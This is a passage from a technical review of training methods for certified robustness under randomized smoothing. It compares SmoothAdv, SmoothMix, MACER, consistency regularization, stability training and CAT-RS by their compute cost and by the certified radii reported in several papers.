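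The difference must therefore come from where the attack computes its gradient. An attack on the clean image exploits the network's behavior close to that image. The noise then moves the image much farther than the attack, whose radius was at most 2. A change that makes the network misclassify the clean image need not do the same to an image that far away. SmoothAdv computes its gradient at the noisy copies, where the smoothed classifier takes its votes. In the version without noise, the network is also never trained on noisy images.

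The forward-only attack, which keeps the smoothed objective but skips the backward computation, rests on an identity known as Stein's lemma:

∇E[F_y(x′ + ε)] = E[(ε/σ²) · F_y(x′ + ε)].

The right-hand side can be computed from the network's outputs alone. If the network tends to give the correct class a higher probability on copies with noise in a certain direction, the gradient points in that direction. The program multiplies each noise vector by the correct-class probability for that copy and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased, and it also works with the base classifier's votes in place of probabilities.

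Salman and colleagues suspected that the attacks were weak because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample. A rough calculation supports this. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the vector ε/σ² has a typical length of about 111. If the correct-class probability is around 0.5, each term in the average is about 55 long, and with eight copies the random part of the average is still about 20 long. Salman and colleagues prove a bound on how fast a smoothed output can change, which limits the length of the true gradient to 0.4/σ, or 0.8. The noise is thus at least 25 times as long as the signal. The random part shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so bringing it down to 0.8 would take about 4,800 copies. Forward computations take less compute than full passes, but not by enough to offset the need for so many copies.

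### SmoothMix: fewer steps, fewer samples, and a softer target

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) keeps the attack on the smoothed classifier but changes what the network learns from it. SmoothAdv limits perturbations to size ρ and always trains the network to predict the original label. If an image already has a certified radius larger than ρ, no perturbation within that limit can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

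They started from a pattern in the confidence of smoothed classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, attacked test images within different distances, and measured the share of votes for the correct class and for the strongest wrong class. On clean images the shares averaged 66% and 24%. After attacks of up to distance 3 they were 14% and 72%, and at distance 5 they were 11% and 82%. The classifier was therefore more confident when wrong on attacked images than when right on clean ones. High confidence in the wrong class gives the attacked image a large certified radius for that class, which takes up space that could belong to the correct class.

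SmoothMix therefore lowers the network's confidence along the line between an image and its attacked version. The search takes T steps of fixed length α along the gradient of the SmoothAdv objective, with no limit on the total change except the product α × T. The method then mixes the original image x with the attacked image x̃, and does the same for the labels:

- mixed image = (1 − λ) · x + λ · x̃
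- mixed label = (1 − λ) · (the smoothed prediction for x) + λ · (equal probability for every class)

The mixing ratio λ is a random number between 0 and ½. Suppose the smoothed prediction gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, there are ten classes, and λ = 0.4. The label for the mixed image gives "frog" a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Jeong and colleagues kept λ below ½ because the attacked image sometimes still looks like the original class, and training the network to be undecided about it could do harm.

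The training loss is the noisy cross-entropy on the original image plus η times the cross-entropy on the mixed image, where η sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. An optional variant replaces the original image with the image after the first attack step. This adds some of the effect of SmoothAdv and takes no extra passes, because the attack has already computed that image.

The search takes T × m passes, the loss on the original image takes m, and the loss on the mixed image takes another m, for a total of (T + 2) × m. The smoothed prediction for x comes from the first attack step. The published algorithm also makes m forward-only passes on the final attacked image, but the loss does not use the result, so a program can skip them.

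On CIFAR-10, Jeong and colleagues trained SmoothMix with T = 4 and m = 2, which takes 12 passes per image. The SmoothAdv models they compared against used T = 10 and m = 8, or 88 passes, more than seven times as many, but SmoothMix had a higher average certified radius at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The saving comes from the smaller T and m. Mixing adds passes, since SmoothAdv would take only 10 at T = 4 and m = 2.

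SmoothMix may need fewer than 12 passes per image. In tests on MNIST at σ = 1.0, Jeong and colleagues varied the number of steps while holding α × T at 8, and a single long step gave almost the same average certified radius as many short ones. They also varied the number of noise samples, m, from 1 to 8. With one sample, the average certified radius still exceeded that of Gaussian augmentation, but ordinary accuracy dropped moderately, and they recommended two or four samples. One step with two samples would take six passes per image. However, MNIST digits are much easier to classify than photographs, and the network was far smaller than the one for CIFAR-10, so this shortcut may hurt results more on CIFAR-10.

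## Maximizing the certified radius without attacks

In the largest SmoothAdv setting, 80 of the 88 passes per image go into the search for an attack. Zhai and colleagues built MACER (short for "maximizing the certified radius"), which takes no attack steps. It uses the formula for the certified radius to estimate each image's radius directly, then adjusts the weights to enlarge it. Like SmoothAdv, it runs several noisy copies of each image through the network.

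### Splitting the certified error

MACER's loss starts from certified accuracy at a chosen radius r. An image can fail that test in two ways, which Zhai and colleagues write as a sum:

certified error = [g(x) ≠ y] + [g(x) = y and CR < r].

Here y is the correct label, CR is the certified radius, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not. The two parts are called the classification error and the robustness error.

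Both errors jump between 0 and 1, so training needs a smoother substitute for each. Zhai and colleagues required each substitute to be at least as large as the error it replaces, to be differentiable with respect to the weights, and to have numerically stable gradients.

For the classification error they used cross-entropy. (With the natural logarithm, a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, not 1, so the bound holds only up to a constant factor.) For the robustness error they used a hinge loss, which applies only to correctly classified images:

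λ · max(r + b − CR, 0), with b > 0 and λ ≥ 1/b.

If CR is below r, then r + b − CR is larger than b, and multiplying by λ makes the loss larger than 1. The loss falls as CR grows and is zero once CR reaches r + b.

### Replacing votes with probabilities

The exact vote shares pA and pB vary smoothly with the weights, but a count over 16 noisy copies has zero gradient, a problem Cohen and colleagues also faced.

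MACER gets around it as SmoothAdv does, by averaging softmax probabilities, and puts the averages into the formula for the radius:

soft radius = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(qA) − Φ⁻¹(qB)),

where qA is the average probability of the correct class and qB is the largest average among the other classes. Zhai and colleagues proved that this is a valid certified radius for a classifier that returns the class with the highest average probability. The proof uses a result of Salman and colleagues: if the image moves by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of an average probability changes by at most d/σ. The correct class can therefore lose d/σ while its rival gains d/σ, and the two cannot meet before d equals the soft radius.

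They used the soft radius only in training. They certified the final networks by counting votes, as Cohen and colleagues did, because this consistently gave larger radii when they compared the two methods.

MACER also uses the sharper softmax that Salman and colleagues had considered for their attacks, which multiplies the class scores by a factor β. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 0.2 on a noisy copy, the softmax gives it a probability of 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 16, which is much closer to the 1 it would get from a hard vote. Salman and colleagues had found that a large β can destabilize training, so Zhai and colleagues used β = 16 only in the robustness loss, which avoided the problem. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this gave an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.556, compared with 0.513 at β = 1 and 0.517 at β = 64.

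### Why the loss needs a hinge

Maximizing the soft radius directly would fail because Φ⁻¹ becomes steep near 0 and 1. Its slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, about 38 at 0.99, about 300 at 0.999 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. As a result, the images that the network already handles best would produce the largest gradients and dominate the weight update.

The hinge removes these images from the robustness loss. In the implementation, Zhai and colleagues set the cutoff through a single number, γ. An image contributes only while

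ξ = Φ⁻¹(qA) − Φ⁻¹(qB)

is below γ, and they proved that the gradient of the capped quantity is bounded. At their setting of γ = 8, the bound is generous. With two classes, qA can rise to 0.99997, where the slope is about 7,500. A value of 8 for ξ corresponds to a radius of 4σ, just above the 3.8σ that certification with 100,000 copies can reach, so the hinge turns off only when there is nothing more to certify. A lower cutoff gives up large radii. With γ = 2, which stops at a radius of σ, the ACR at σ = 0.25 fell from 0.556 to 0.455.

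### One image through the algorithm

Take a picture of a frog, three classes, σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8. To keep the example short, it uses four noisy copies and the same probabilities in both losses. The network's outputs are invented:

| Noisy copy | Frog | Bird | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
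| Average | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

1. The program draws the four noise vectors, runs the copies through the network and averages the outputs.
2. The classification loss is −log 0.80 = 0.22. MACER takes the logarithm after averaging, whereas Gaussian augmentation takes it separately for each copy.
3. Frog has the highest average, so the image is correctly classified and the robustness loss applies. The runner-up is bird.
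4. ξ = Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.15) = 0.84 + 1.04 = 1.88. The soft radius is 0.125 × 1.88 ≈ 0.23.
5. The robustness loss is λ · σ/2 · (γ − ξ) = 1.5 × 6.12 ≈ 9.18.
6. The program computes the gradient of the total, 9.41, and updates the weights.

The gradient matters more than the size of the loss. Raising the average probability of frog by 0.01 lowers the classification loss by about 0.012 and the robustness loss by about 0.054. Lowering the probability of bird by 0.01 reduces the robustness loss by a further 0.064. Most of the gradient therefore comes from the robustness loss, which training lowers by increasing the radius.

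If the averages had been 0.40 for frog and 0.45 for bird, the image would be misclassified and only the classification loss, 0.92, would remain. If they had been 0.99999 and 0.000005, ξ would be about 8.7 and the robustness loss would be zero.

### Counting the passes

The noisy copies go through the network once in each training step, forward and backward. All the later steps are arithmetic on a few averages. With m noise samples per image (the MACER paper writes k), the cost is

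passes per image = m.

SmoothAdv takes (T + 1) × m. At the same m, MACER would be T + 1 times cheaper per epoch, but Zhai and colleagues used more samples and more epochs than the SmoothAdv models they compared it with. The last column of the table gives the total relative to Gaussian augmentation on the same dataset:

| Dataset and method | Passes per image per epoch | Epochs | Passes per image in the whole run | Relative to Gaussian augmentation |
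|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 (T = 10, m = 8) | 88 | 150 | 13,200 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 and 1.0 (T = 10, m = 2) | 22 | 150 | 3,300 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER (m = 16) | 16 | 440 | 7,040 | 47 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 (T = 2, m = 1) | 3 | 90 | 270 | 3 |
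| ImageNet, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 and 1.0 (T = 1, m = 1) | 2 | 90 | 180 | 2 |
| ImageNet, MACER (m = 2) | 2 | 120 | 240 | 2.7 |

On CIFAR-10, MACER needs about half as many passes as SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25, but more than twice as many at the two higher noise levels, where the best SmoothAdv model used only two samples. The MACER paper nevertheless lists the same training time for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, based on the number of passes, MACER should take 11% less time to train than SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25 and more time at the higher noise levels. Zhai and colleagues measured a 39% reduction at σ = 0.25.

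The noisy copies account for almost all the compute, so one way to reduce it is to avoid sampling them. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021) maximizes the radius, as MACER does, but tracks how the noise spreads through the network's layers instead of sampling noisy copies.

### How much the extra copies and epochs contribute

Zhai and colleagues varied the number of noise samples on CIFAR-10, with λ fixed at 12:

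| Noise samples m | Passes per image over 440 epochs | ACR at σ = 0.25 | ACR at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 0.448 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 880 | 0.519 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 1,760 | 0.517 | 0.665 |
| 8 | 3,520 | 0.538 | 0.699 |
| 16 | 7,040 | 0.556 | 0.712 |

With an eighth of the passes, two samples give 93% of the ACR that sixteen give at σ = 0.25, and 83% at σ = 0.5. Each row is one training run, and the slight drop in ACR from two to four samples at σ = 0.25 suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

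Using a single copy (m = 1) works poorly at σ = 0.5. Ordinary accuracy fell to 36%, and the ACR was 0.306, well below the 0.491 of Gaussian augmentation, which also uses one copy. With m = 1, the robustness loss applies only when the copy is already classified correctly, and it pushes that copy toward higher confidence, while misclassified copies receive only the much weaker cross-entropy gradient. This imbalance may explain the drop.

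The runs with λ = 0 keep the 16 copies but drop the robustness loss, which separates the effect of the radius term from that of the extra compute. Their ACR was 0.488 at σ = 0.25 and 0.515 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.416 and 0.491 for Gaussian augmentation and 0.556 and 0.726 for the best MACER models. Extra copies, a longer schedule or both therefore account for about half of MACER's gain over Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, but only a tenth at σ = 0.5.

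To check whether MACER does better only because it trains for longer, Zhai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 runs with 150 epochs. At σ = 0.25 the ACR was 0.531, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.538, and at σ = 0.5 it was 0.712, slightly above SmoothAdv's 0.709. The longer schedule thus accounts for MACER's lead at σ = 0.25, but even with the short one MACER nearly matches SmoothAdv there, using 2,400 passes per image instead of 13,200. At σ = 0.5 the saving is smaller, with 2,400 passes against 3,300. They did not train SmoothAdv for 440 epochs, so the comparison cannot show whether SmoothAdv would also have improved with longer training.

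The choice of test images matters as much as the schedule. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, certified the released MACER networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and got a lower average certified radius (ACR) than Zhai and colleagues had. They traced the difference to the MACER code's default of certifying 500 consecutive images. On the full test set, MACER's ACR was 0.531, 0.691 and 0.744 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best SmoothAdv models reached 0.544, 0.717 and 0.785, slightly ahead of MACER at every noise level, whereas MACER had been slightly ahead in the original comparison.

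MACER still improves clearly on Gaussian augmentation. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) puts the gain in ACR at 10–20%, for more than ten times the training compute, but the first figure fits ImageNet and the second fits CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, MACER raised the ACR by 15–17% in Zhai and colleagues' results, with only 2.7 times as many passes as Gaussian augmentation. On CIFAR-10, it takes 47 times as many passes, and Jeong and Shin's figures imply gains of 25–37%.

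### The objection to the softmax replacement

Jeong and Shin also criticize replacing votes with probabilities, as both SmoothAdv and MACER do. A vote counts in full whether the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 or 0.999, so a moderately confident base classifier can have a large certified radius but a small soft radius.

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy. Every vote is correct, so certification returns the maximum radius of about 3.8σ, but the soft radius at β = 1 is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25σ. Training on the soft radius would keep pushing this network toward higher confidence, even though its certified radius cannot grow. Jeong and Shin argue that replacing the certified radius with the soft radius rules out many of the best solutions.

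As evidence, Jeong and Shin made 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST test image and plotted the log-probability gap, the logarithm of the correct class's probability minus that of the strongest wrong class. The plot extends to gaps of about 12 for SmoothAdv and about 800 for MACER. A gap of 12 means that the correct class is some 160,000 times as probable as its rival. A network trained with Jeong and Shin's own method had smaller gaps that varied less from copy to copy. They attribute MACER's large gaps to its objective, which widens the difference between the two highest average outputs and so lets the outputs grow without limit.

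This explanation leaves out the hinge and the factor β. At β = 16, the network in the example has a probability of 0.9985 on every copy and a soft radius of about 3σ. Its scores for the two classes differ by 0.41. A difference of 0.65 would raise the soft radius to 4σ, where the robustness loss stops. If the copies agree, MACER's robustness loss therefore stops at an ordinary probability of about 0.66. If a few copies remain wrong, the average cannot reach the cutoff and the loss continues, which may be how the scores grow so large.

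The histogram shows that MACER produced very large scores on one image of a simple dataset, but not that these scores reduced robustness. MACER's lower ACR on the full CIFAR-10 test set is consistent with the objection, but SmoothAdv uses the same replacement and did better.

### AdvMacer: putting the attack back

If MACER's cost comes largely from its long schedule, a method that learns in fewer epochs could afford an attack. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, combined the two approaches in AdvMacer. For each image, it runs the SmoothAdv attack for T steps and then computes the MACER loss on the attacked image instead of the original:

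loss = cross-entropy at x̂ + λ · (hinge loss on the soft radius at x̂).

The cross-entropy pushes the network to classify the attacked image x̂ correctly, and the hinge loss pushes for a large radius around it. If the attack moves an image by 0.5 and the smoothed classifier is correct at x̂ with a certified radius of 0.6, the certified ball around x̂ contains the original image and extends 1.1 from it in the direction of the attack, where the boundary is likely to be closest. The method depends on the cross-entropy term because enlarging the radius around a misclassified x̂ could shrink the radius of the original image.

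The radius term needs only the outputs that the weight update computes anyway, so AdvMacer takes as many passes as SmoothAdv, (T + 1) × m. Liu and colleagues state that it trains three times as fast as MACER. Their settings allow a check:

| Dataset and noise level | AdvMacer passes per image in the whole run | MACER passes per image in the whole run | MACER / AdvMacer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 and 0.5 (T = 2, m = 8) | 24 × 150 = 3,600 | 7,040 | 2.0 |
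| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 (T = 2, m = 4) | 12 × 150 = 1,800 | 7,040 | 3.9 |
| SVHN, σ = 0.25 and 0.5 (T = 2, m = 4) | 12 × 150 = 1,800 | 7,040 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet (T = 1, m = 1) | 2 × 90 = 180 | 240 | 1.3 |

SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3.9 depending on the setting, and the training times that Liu and colleagues report follow the same pattern. The threefold figure matches the ratio of epochs, 440 to 150, but an AdvMacer epoch at σ = 0.25 takes one and a half times as many passes as a MACER epoch. Their example of a fourfold speedup with a 7% higher ACR combines results from two noise levels. The ACR values come from σ = 0.25, where AdvMacer was about twice as fast, and the training time comes from σ = 1.0, where the ACR was only 3% higher.

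The comparison also depends on MACER's long schedule. Liu and colleagues did not include the 150-epoch version from Zhai and colleagues, which takes 2,400 passes per image, a third fewer than AdvMacer at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5.

They further report that AdvMacer's ACR exceeds MACER's by up to 124% after equal training time at σ = 1.0, based on ACR recorded every 25 epochs. A full AdvMacer run takes about as long as the first 107 epochs of MACER. Liu and colleagues say they followed Zhai and colleagues' configuration for σ = 1.0, which sets λ to zero until the learning rate first drops, at epoch 200. MACER would therefore have been training without its radius term throughout those 107 epochs.

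SmoothAdv takes the same number of passes as AdvMacer, so comparing the two is the fairer test of the added radius term. AdvMacer raised the ACR on CIFAR-10 from 0.541 to 0.554 at σ = 0.25, from 0.735 to 0.742 at σ = 0.5, and from 0.758 to 0.794 at σ = 1.0. The gains at the two lower noise levels are small for an evaluation on 500 images. For MACER at σ = 0.25, three papers report ACRs of 0.518, 0.531 and 0.556 with nominally the same settings, and this spread is wider than AdvMacer's lead over SmoothAdv at that noise level.

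On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues retrained MACER and obtained an ACR of 0.438, 0.628 and 0.634 at the three noise levels, while Zhai and colleagues had reported 0.544, 0.831 and 1.008. The retrained networks have a lower ACR than even the Gaussian augmentation models in Zhai and colleagues' comparison. This suggests that something went wrong in the retraining and that AdvMacer's large lead over MACER on ImageNet is weak evidence for the method.

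## Consistency regularization: two noisy copies per image

Jeong and Shin's consistency regularization trains the network on two noisy copies of each image and adds a penalty when the two predictions differ. It doesn't rely on attacks for robustness, as SmoothAdv does, or on an estimate of the certified radius, as MACER does. The penalty depends only on outputs that the weight update computes anyway, so training takes 2 passes per image.

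### Why agreement is enough

Jeong and Shin split the certified error as MACER does and leave the classification error to cross-entropy. For the robustness error, which counts correctly classified images with a radius below r, they look for an upper bound. Since R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), the radius is below r exactly when pA is below Φ(r/σ). Ignoring whether the label is correct can only add images to the count, so

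robustness error ≤ [pA < Φ(r/σ)].

For σ = 0.5 and r = 1.0, Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, so the bound is zero for any image if the network assigns the same class to at least 97.7% of its noisy copies. If the network returns identical probabilities for every noisy copy, pA is 1 and the bound is zero at every radius.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the votes can be unanimous while the probabilities vary. Unlike a large soft radius, the condition does not require high confidence.

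The bound also does not depend on the correct label, so the penalty applies even to misclassified images. On those images it makes the wrong prediction more stable, and only the cross-entropy loss counteracts this.

### The loss for two noisy copies

Let p₁, …, pₘ be the class probabilities on m noisy copies of an image, and let p̄ be their mean. The training loss is

loss = average cross-entropy + λ · average of KL(p̄ ‖ pᵢ) + η · H(p̄).

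The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p̄ ‖ pᵢ), is the sum over classes of p̄ · log(p̄/pᵢ). It is zero when copy i has the same probabilities as the mean and grows as the two differ more. H(p̄) is the entropy of the mean, the sum over classes of −p̄ · log p̄, which is low when one class dominates and highest when all classes are equally likely. Jeong and Shin usually fixed η at 0.5 and adjusted λ, using values from 5 to 20 when they added the regularizer to Gaussian augmentation.

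Suppose there are three classes, frog, bird and cat, and the image shows a frog. On one noisy copy the network outputs 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and on the other 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The mean is 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07. For the first copy,

KL = 0.70 · log(0.70/0.90) + 0.23 · log(0.23/0.06) + 0.07 · log(0.07/0.04) ≈ 0.172.

The second copy gives 0.083, and the average is 0.128. The table compares this network with one that outputs the mean on both copies and one that gives every class the same probability:

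| Outputs | Cross-entropy | KL | Entropy of the mean | Loss at λ = 10, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven (frog 0.90 and 0.50) | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Steady (frog 0.70 on both) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Undecided (one third each) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.65 |

The uneven and steady networks have the same average output, and each classifies both copies as frog. The consistency term accounts for nearly all of the difference between their losses.

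The undecided network has a lower loss than the uneven one, although it has learned nothing about frogs. Jeong and Shin include the entropy term to counter this. Without it, the loss would be 1.10 for the undecided network and 1.68 for the uneven one. At λ = 10, the term narrows this gap but does not close it. At λ = 5, the uneven network has the lower loss, 1.43 against 1.65.

### Why two copies are the minimum

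With a single noisy copy, the mean is that copy's own prediction, and the KL term is zero whatever the network outputs. What remains is Gaussian augmentation with an entropy penalty. The comparison needs at least two copies, so the smallest possible cost is

passes per image = m = 2.

Two copies give only a rough estimate of how much the predictions vary. When the differences are small, the KL term behaves like a variance, and its expected value with m copies is (m − 1)/m of its value with unlimited copies. That fraction is zero at m = 1, half at m = 2, and seven eighths at m = 8. Doubling λ corrects the expected value at m = 2 without extra passes.

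Jeong and Shin varied m on MNIST and measured the average certified radius (ACR):

| Noisy copies m | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.926 | 1.657 | 1.740 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 1.666 | 1.756 |
| 8 | 0.929 | 1.667 | 1.762 |

Using eight copies takes four times as many passes as using two and raises the ACR by at most 1.3%. The gain at σ = 1.0 is probably real, since repeated runs with two copies had a standard deviation of only 0.002, but it is small for the extra compute. These results are from MNIST, and the benefit could be larger on photographs. Jeong and Shin used two copies throughout their CIFAR-10 experiments.

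A CIFAR-10 run of 150 epochs takes 300 passes per image, less than a tenth of what MACER or the best SmoothAdv model at σ = 0.5 needs. Measured training time was a little under twice that of Gaussian augmentation. On ImageNet, the SmoothAdv models in Jeong and Shin's comparison used one attack step and one noise sample, so they also took 2 passes per image per epoch. Their ACR was slightly higher than that of consistency regularization at σ = 0.5 and clearly higher at σ = 1.0.

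Consistency regularization is still used because it adds little compute to training. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* trains a separate network to choose a noise level for each image, and adds the consistency loss to that network's training because this is the fastest of the competitive methods.

### Setting λ

A larger λ trades ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii, up to a point. These are Jeong and Shin's results on MNIST at σ = 1.0:

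| λ | ACR | Accuracy at r = 0 (%) | Certified accuracy at r = 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.619 | 96.3 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 1.714 | 96.0 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 1.740 | 95.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 1.735 | 94.1 | 22.1 |
| 20 | 1.720 | 93.0 | 23.4 |
| 25 | 1.226 | 73.2 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 0.846 | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 0.456 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

The choice of λ hardly matters between 5 and 20. Above 20, the network begins to give the same answer regardless of the image. At λ = 50 it is right about 15% of the time, and most of those correct answers have the largest radius that certification can return. Jeong and Shin consider this desirable in a setting that controls the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The sudden drop between 20 and 25 is a risk for someone paying for the training run, because the safe range may differ on another dataset.

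In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) kept the CIFAR-10 values of λ for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Compared with Gaussian augmentation, consistency regularization lowered ordinary accuracy from 49% to 39% at σ = 0.25 and from 37% to 24% at σ = 0.5. The ACR still rose, but less than with SmoothAdv or MACER. A smaller λ might have worked better, but testing each value would have required another training run. Jeong and Shin themselves had lowered η from 0.5 to 0.1 on ImageNet at σ = 1.0.

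Consistency regularization needs less tuning than SmoothAdv or MACER. It has two settings, λ and η, while Jeong and Shin count four each for the other two methods. The best SmoothAdv models came from a search over hundreds of networks. The SmoothAdv settings that were best for the 110-layer network gave a lower ACR than a standard SmoothAdv configuration on networks with 20 and 40 layers. Consistency regularization with λ = 10 worked well on both, although its ACR was slightly lower than that of the standard SmoothAdv configuration.

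### Other forms of the loss

Jeong and Shin also tried two simpler penalties on MNIST at σ = 1.0. One is the squared difference between the probabilities on two noisy copies, and the other is the KL term without the entropy term. At λ = 5, the squared difference gave an ACR of 1.732, the KL term alone 1.729, and the full loss 1.740, compared with 1.620 for Gaussian augmentation. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making the predictions on the two copies agree, and the exact form of the penalty matters little.

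They found that both simpler penalties often push predictions too close to equal probabilities when λ is large, and concluded that the entropy term is important. Their numbers support that conclusion only for moderate λ. At λ = 50, training with the KL term alone gave an ACR of 1.707, while the ACR of the full loss in the table above had fallen to 0.456.

The entropy term may have caused the collapse. In their appendix, Jeong and Shin label the full loss "cross-entropy" in this comparison, and the consistency loss reduces to a cross-entropy only when η equals λ. If η rose with λ in these runs, the penalty on an uncertain mean prediction would have had up to 100 times its usual weight, and a network can avoid that penalty by confidently giving every image the same label.

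### Stability training: a clean copy and a noisy copy

An earlier method also penalizes disagreement, but between a noisy copy and the original image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, adapted it from work on classifying noisy images and called it stability training. Its loss is

loss = cross-entropy on the clean image + γ · (cross-entropy between the clean and the noisy prediction).

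Li and colleagues say that stability training adds almost no computation. That is fair relative to adversarial training, the comparison they had in mind, but the network still has to process two versions of each image. This takes 2 passes, the same as consistency regularization.

Li et al. reported much better certificates with stability training than without it and claimed that it generally beats Gaussian augmentation. Jeong and Shin could not confirm this on CIFAR-10. They tried five weights for the stability term at each noise level, and even the best gave an ACR 0.003 to 0.016 below that of Gaussian augmentation. With weights of 5 or more, the network's accuracy was 10–11%, about the same as guessing. On MNIST, stability training raised the ACR by about 1%. Jeong, Kim and Shin later averaged five runs at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and got an ACR of 0.525 with stability training and 0.541 with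 Gaussian augmentation, but the runs varied enough that the two are hard to tell apart.

Jeong and Shin's explanation is that stability training requires the network to do well on both clean and noisy images, while the smoothed classifier uses only noisy ones. Half the passes therefore process clean images, which certification never uses. Stability training also trains the network to match its clean-image prediction on the noisy copy, rather than the correct label, so if that prediction is wrong, the network learns the same mistake on the noisy copy. Consistency regularization uses two noisy copies and trains the network on both with the correct label.

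The formula probably explains the collapse at large weights. The cross-entropy between two predictions equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, here the clean prediction. A large γ therefore favors confident predictions as strongly as matching ones, and predicting the same class with high confidence for every image minimizes both terms.

### Adding the regularizer to SmoothAdv

The penalty works with any loss that trains the network to classify noisy images, so Jeong and Shin also added it to SmoothAdv. The penalty adds no passes if it reuses the outputs from SmoothAdv's weight update, but the attack still has to run. At the best CIFAR-10 settings for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, training takes 22 passes per image, compared with 2 without the attack.

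The combination had the highest ACR in their CIFAR-10 tests at both of those noise levels, but at σ = 0.5 its lead over consistency regularization alone was below 1%, and it took eleven times as many passes. It also needed a much smaller λ, of 1 or 2. On ImageNet, the KL term would require a second copy, which would double the passes for one-step SmoothAdv with m = 1 from 2 to 4.

### Confidence-aware training

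Consistency regularization applies the same penalty to every image. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that some images should not have a large radius, because a network could classify all their noisy copies correctly only by memorizing the noise. Their method, CAT-RS (confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing), sorts images by the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. When the smoothed classifier labels an image correctly, this share estimates pA and so indicates the certified radius.

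With m = 4 noisy copies, a training step works as follows:

1. The program runs the four copies through the network and computes the share that are correct, p.
2. It draws a random number K between 0 and 4, as if flipping four coins that each come up heads with probability p, and replaces 0 by 1.
3. It adds up the K smallest cross-entropy losses and divides by four. Suppose the losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and K is 3. The result is 0.2, and the copy with the loss of 2.0 has no effect on the weights.
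4. If K is 4, it adds λ times a second loss, which comes from an attack on the noise.

An image receives the second loss every time if all four copies are classified correctly, 32% of the time if three are, and 6% of the time if two are.

The attack starts from each noise vector and takes T steps to find a vector within a distance of 1.0 for which the network's prediction differs most from a target. The target is a soft label, the vote shares from another classifier already trained with Gaussian augmentation. If those shares give "frog" 90%, training does not push the network's own probability toward 100%. Unlike SmoothAdv, CAT-RS changes each copy separately and trains on the worst result, so it does not have to replace the votes with averaged probabilities.

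The four original copies take m passes, the attack takes T × m, and training on the altered copies takes up to m more:

passes per image = (T + 2) × m.

On CIFAR-10, T = 4 and m = 4, which gives 24 passes, twelve times as many as consistency regularization, but Jeong, Kim and Shin measured only 2.9 times the training time. On ImageNet they reduced the settings to T = 1 and m = 2, which gives 6 passes. The published algorithm attacks the copies of every image and then discards the result when K is below m. Since it draws K before the attack, a program could save some passes by skipping those images.

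The soft labels require computation that the formula leaves out. Besides training the other classifier, the program runs 10,000 noisy copies of every CIFAR-10 training image through it, or 500 million forward passes. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues measured for certification, this takes about 21 hours on one GPU, close to the 25 hours that Jeong, Kim and Shin report for the training run. They do not mention this step when they compare the computation required for training. The labels always come from a classifier with σ = 0.25, so one set works for every noise level. Simpler targets avoid the step and lower the ACR only slightly. In tests with a 20-layer network at σ = 0.5, the ACR was 0.710 with the soft labels, 0.701 with the ordinary labels and 0.694 with the network's own average prediction.

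In the same tests, most of the gain came from the attack loss. Applied alone to all images, it gave an ACR of 0.685, compared with 0.523 for Gaussian augmentation, and sorting the images by confidence added a few hundredths more. Step 3 alone gave 0.508, slightly below Gaussian augmentation. Going from four copies to eight lowered the ACR from 0.710 to 0.697. With the full-size network on CIFAR-10, CAT-RS had an ACR 2–8% higher than consistency regularization, and the gain was largest at σ = 1.0.

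## Published training times and why they disagree

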